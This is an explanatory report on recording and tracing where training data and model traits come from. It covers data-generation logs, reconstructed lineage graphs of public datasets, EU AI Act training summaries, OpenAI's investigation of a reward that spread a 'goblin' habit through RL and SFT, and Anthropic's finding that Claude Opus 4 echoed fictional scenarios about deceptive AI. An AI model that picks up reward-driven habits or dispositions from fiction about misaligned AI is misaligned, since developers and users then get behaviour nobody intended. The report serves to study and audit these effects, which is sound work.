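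Each source prompt needs the same identifier in every stage, so that an example deleted from one stage doesn't remain as a copy in another. The order in which training used the examples matters most for methods such as MAGIC, which replay the training run batch by batch.

Records need different fields when the teacher doesn't write the answers. In RL, the record has to include every rollout in a group and its score. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the developer needs to know which specialist handled each prompt. Saving the specialist's probabilities would be impractical. With Solar Open 2's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and four bytes per number, they would take nearly 800 kilobytes for each token of text, or about 8 gigabytes for a rollout of 10,000 tokens. Saving the rollout and the specialist's checkpoint takes much less space, and the developer can recompute the probabilities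 from them when needed.

### Recording while the data is made

Software can create most of these fields automatically. CuratorKIT, an open-source library from Lexsi Labs for generating and filtering training data, does this (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Each training example carries a list of every step it has been through. Later steps add entries but never change earlier ones. An entry contains the step's name and version, the time, a hash of the settings (a short code that changes if any setting does) and free-form notes. When a model writes text, the library puts the model's identifier in the notes.

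CuratorKIT also saves the answers it rejects. One of its filters uses a judge model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the source document supports an answer. Answers that score below the default threshold of 0.7 go into a separate file with the score, the specific problems the judge found and the name of the filter. In the experiment on agents that delete files, a record like this would have shown which prompts were missing from the student's data.

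The library can also repair failed answers. It may ask the model again at a lower temperature or with a stricter prompt, or have it rewrite an answer to improve the quality it scored worst on. In preference data, the rewritten answer then becomes the chosen one. A label that named only the generating model would omit these steps, even though the stricter prompt or the judge's feedback could easily have introduced a trait.

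The developer still has to fill some gaps. A hash can show that two runs had the same settings but not what those settings were, so the developer also has to keep the configuration file. CuratorKIT automatically strips the written reasoning from reasoning models' outputs, and that reasoning can contain traits such as date confusion. The library's work ends when it exports the dataset, so the training program has to record the stage and order in which the data is used, keeping the same identifiers.

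### Reconstructing the history of public datasets

Developers also train on datasets that other people assembled from older ones, usually without such records. Two studies from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried to reconstruct the histories of such datasets from documents. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a platform that compares fine-tuning datasets and maps where they came from. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) extends that map and studies it in more detail.

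Both studies use language-model agents and nearly the same procedure:

1. Start with a well-known dataset and collect its page on the Hugging Face website, along with any papers, code repositories and blog posts that the page links to.
2. Decide which of the other datasets mentioned there were actually used to build it, leaving out those that served only as benchmarks or comparisons.
3. For each source, record how the new dataset used it, the passage that supports the link, and a level of confidence.
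4. Repeat the process for every source, until the agents reach datasets with no identifiable sources or ones released before 2020.

| | *OpenDataArena* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting datasets | 70 | 83 |
| Datasets in the finished graph | 411 | 430 |
| Links between them | 941 | 971 |
| Average depth, mathematics | 5.18 | 2.92 |
| Average depth, code | 4.15 | 2.12 |
| Average depth, science | 3.71 | 2.82 |
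| Average depth, general | 4.83 | 1.05 |

Depth is roughly the number of links from a dataset back to its earliest sources. The two studies' graphs are almost the same size, but the depths differ greatly. The order of the fields also changes, with science the shallowest in the first study and general data the shallowest in the second. The most likely reason is that the studies averaged over different sets of datasets, so these figures shouldn't be read as facts about the fields.

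The finding that many new datasets draw on a few old ones is more reliable. Li and colleagues report that 19 datasets draw directly on MATH, which contains competition problems, and 14 on GSM8K, which contains school-level ones. Modern mixtures can have long histories. The SFT mixture of Tülu 3, which Olmo 3 reused, has 18 direct sources and a depth of 8. Even for a model as open as Olmo 3, the released data is several steps removed from its original sources.

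### Checks and errors in the graphs

Both teams had the agents match informal dataset names to exact Hugging Face entries, discard links without supporting evidence, and send low-confidence links to human experts. Li and colleagues also removed any link whose source was newer than the dataset supposedly built from it.

The last check depends on correct dates, and at least one date is wrong. Li and colleagues list September 2021 as the release date of FineWeb, a collection of web text that Hugging Face released in 2024. The check would therefore delete FineWeb's genuine links to any source released between then and 2024. Humans review only the doubtful links, so confident mistakes can also go uncorrected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither graph can include a source that a dataset's creators forgot to mention or chose to hide.

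Li and colleagues' strongest results come from comparing the datasets' contents. They looked for examples with the same instruction, input and answer, and found that duplicates made up more than 1 per cent of the examples in 17 of the 83 starting datasets. The highest share was 46 per cent, in open-instruct-v1, which includes an older dataset called Self-Instruct twice, once directly and once through Alpaca. A developer who deleted only the direct copy to remove a trait would leave the copy included through Alpaca.

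They also searched for benchmark questions, which are useful for tracing because each has a known origin. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark, although its creators did not add the benchmark. The problems could have come from either of two sources it drew on, one containing 3,502 of the benchmark's problems and the other 2,554. At least 1,650 of the benchmark's problems are in both sources, so removing one source might hardly reduce the contamination.

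A more basic limitation for tracing dispositions is that the graphs link datasets, not models. One of the five types of link in Li and colleagues' graph is distillation, where a stronger teacher writes new answers to an existing dataset's questions. If this happens twice, the graph shows two ancestors for the newest dataset, but they supplied only its questions, and the latest teacher wrote all the answers. The record for each link has no separate field for the teacher. When a description is too vague to classify, the agents may also label the link as direct inclusion, which implies that the old answers are still there. Adding the teacher's name and version to each distillation link would make the graphs much more useful for tracing dispositions.

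### What developers have to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of each model's training content, following the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

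The template covers every stage from pretraining to alignment and has a section on synthetic data. Developers must state whether they trained on other models' outputs, including through distillation or AI feedback in RL. They must name any general-purpose model they used that is on the market and link to that model's summary if one exists. For other models, including their own unreleased ones, they must provide some information but need not give a name.

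This information is enough to identify some teachers, but not to trace a trait to one of them. Developers don't have to report what each teacher did, at which stage, or how much of the data it generated. They can leave out models that only cleaned or labelled data, such as the classifier that sorted Olmo 3's web pages. Ready-made public datasets, even those generated by a model, belong in a different section, where developers need to name only datasets that make up more than 3 per cent of their public data of that type. That section has no field for the models that generated the data, so a developer who trained on a small public dataset of GPT-4.1's answers could complete the form correctly without mentioning GPT-4.1.

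The European Commission designed the summary mainly to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection, and limited the detail to protect trade secrets. It mentions that the public may want to know about distillation, but for reasons of competition, not safety.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Three of the five got full marks for the transparency of the part about synthetic and other data. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 got 60 per cent because its developers had left out one field and put the information in the next. Phi-4 got 9 per cent.

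Many more summaries have appeared since. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 of them, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab could not find one.

Two OpenAI summaries name some of the models that generated synthetic training data, but neither links a model to a stage or dataset. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Both use the word "including", so the lists may be incomplete, and both add that "specialized internal and third-party models" also generated data, without naming any.

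Both summaries also state that OpenAI may train on people's use of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Those conversations contain answers from earlier models, but it is unclear whether OpenAI trains on the answers or only on what the users wrote. If it trains on the answers, earlier models are also teachers through these conversations, a route that the section on synthetic data does not cover.

The AI Accountability Lab gave the synthetic-data part of the GPT-5.5 summary 93 out of 100 for transparency and 71 for usefulness, compared with 68 and 48 for the whole summary. Those scores are fair for following the template, but a developer can score well without publishing enough for an outsider to trace a trait to a teacher model.

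### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) investigates a trait that had spread across several of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. This did not seem alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 used the words much more.

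The first useful clue was the system prompt for Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, which called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The investigators then used Codex to compare RL rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined. Comparing answers to the same task was a good choice because only reward differences within a task affect training.

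This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but they also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore measured how often the model mentioned the creatures at different points in training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had risen from 1 to 4 per cent of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.02 to 0.08 per cent without it. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had apparently spread to other conversations.

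Some of the model's rollouts then became training data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and further checks found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI concludes that the reward started the habit and that SFT on the model's own rollouts strengthened it. This explanation is convincing because users' conversations, reward scores and training data all support it, although almost all of this evidence is correlational, as the table shows.

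| Finding | Type of evidence | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most goblins appeared under Nerdy | Correlation across conversations | People who choose Nerdy may ask about fantasy more often |
| The Nerdy reward gave creature answers higher scores | Correlation within each task | Those answers may have been more playful in other ways |
| Mentions rose together with and without the Nerdy prompt | Correlation over one training run | Something else in training may have raised both |
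| GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many goblins | Search of the data | GPT-5.5 might have learned the habit without them |
| Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy in March | Intervention on the product | Removing the prompt changes when the habit appears, not what the model has learned |

OpenAI could easily test the second finding by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same answers and scoring them again. Lower scores would mean the reward favoured the creatures themselves, while unchanged scores would mean it favoured the playful style in which they appeared.

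The only two interventions with a visible effect on users came after training, and neither changed the model's weights. OpenAI retired Nerdy, and it added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex because that model had started training before OpenAI found the cause. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for cases where a creature is clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

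For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing the creature words. Doing both is a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, but it can't show which one mattered. Either the reward or the data might be enough to cause them by itself, so finding out would take four training runs, with the reward present or absent and the data filtered or unfiltered, and OpenAI reported no such runs.

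Keyword filtering probably suits this trait, as it did the goblin habit that Bhalla and colleagues planted on purpose. But if the reward also taught the models to be playful in general, that playfulness may have survived in the rollouts left after filtering. OpenAI names GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 among the models that generated data for GPT-6 Astra, so the playfulness could have spread to that model through their data.

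The investigators needed internal records of the system prompt behind each conversation, the reward for each rollout, and which rollouts went into SFT. GPT-5.5's public summary includes none of this. It names GPT-5.4, which may have written some of the goblin examples, but an outsider who examined GPT-5.4 would have found the same habit and no sign of the reward that had probably caused it.

### Claude and the fictional scenarios

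Anthropic described a related problem in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, its published report on the model's testing. Some training datasets had led the model to repeat details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI.

A name or technical detail invented for one set of scenarios is much easier to trace than a mention of goblins, because it has few possible sources and a developer can search the training data for it. Goblins appear in so much ordinary text that one in an answer could come from almost anywhere. A match for an invented detail is strong evidence of where it came from, even without a retraining experiment.

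A model can repeat a name from a story about a deceptive AI without becoming more deceptive itself, so the repetition is weak evidence about the model's dispositions. Such stories are still some cause for concern, because descriptions of AI in pretraining data can affect how well aligned a model is. To find out whether these stories had that effect, a developer would have to train a second model without them and compare how the two models behave, as well as what they repeat. A record that marked the stories as fiction about misaligned AI would make them easy to find and leave out.
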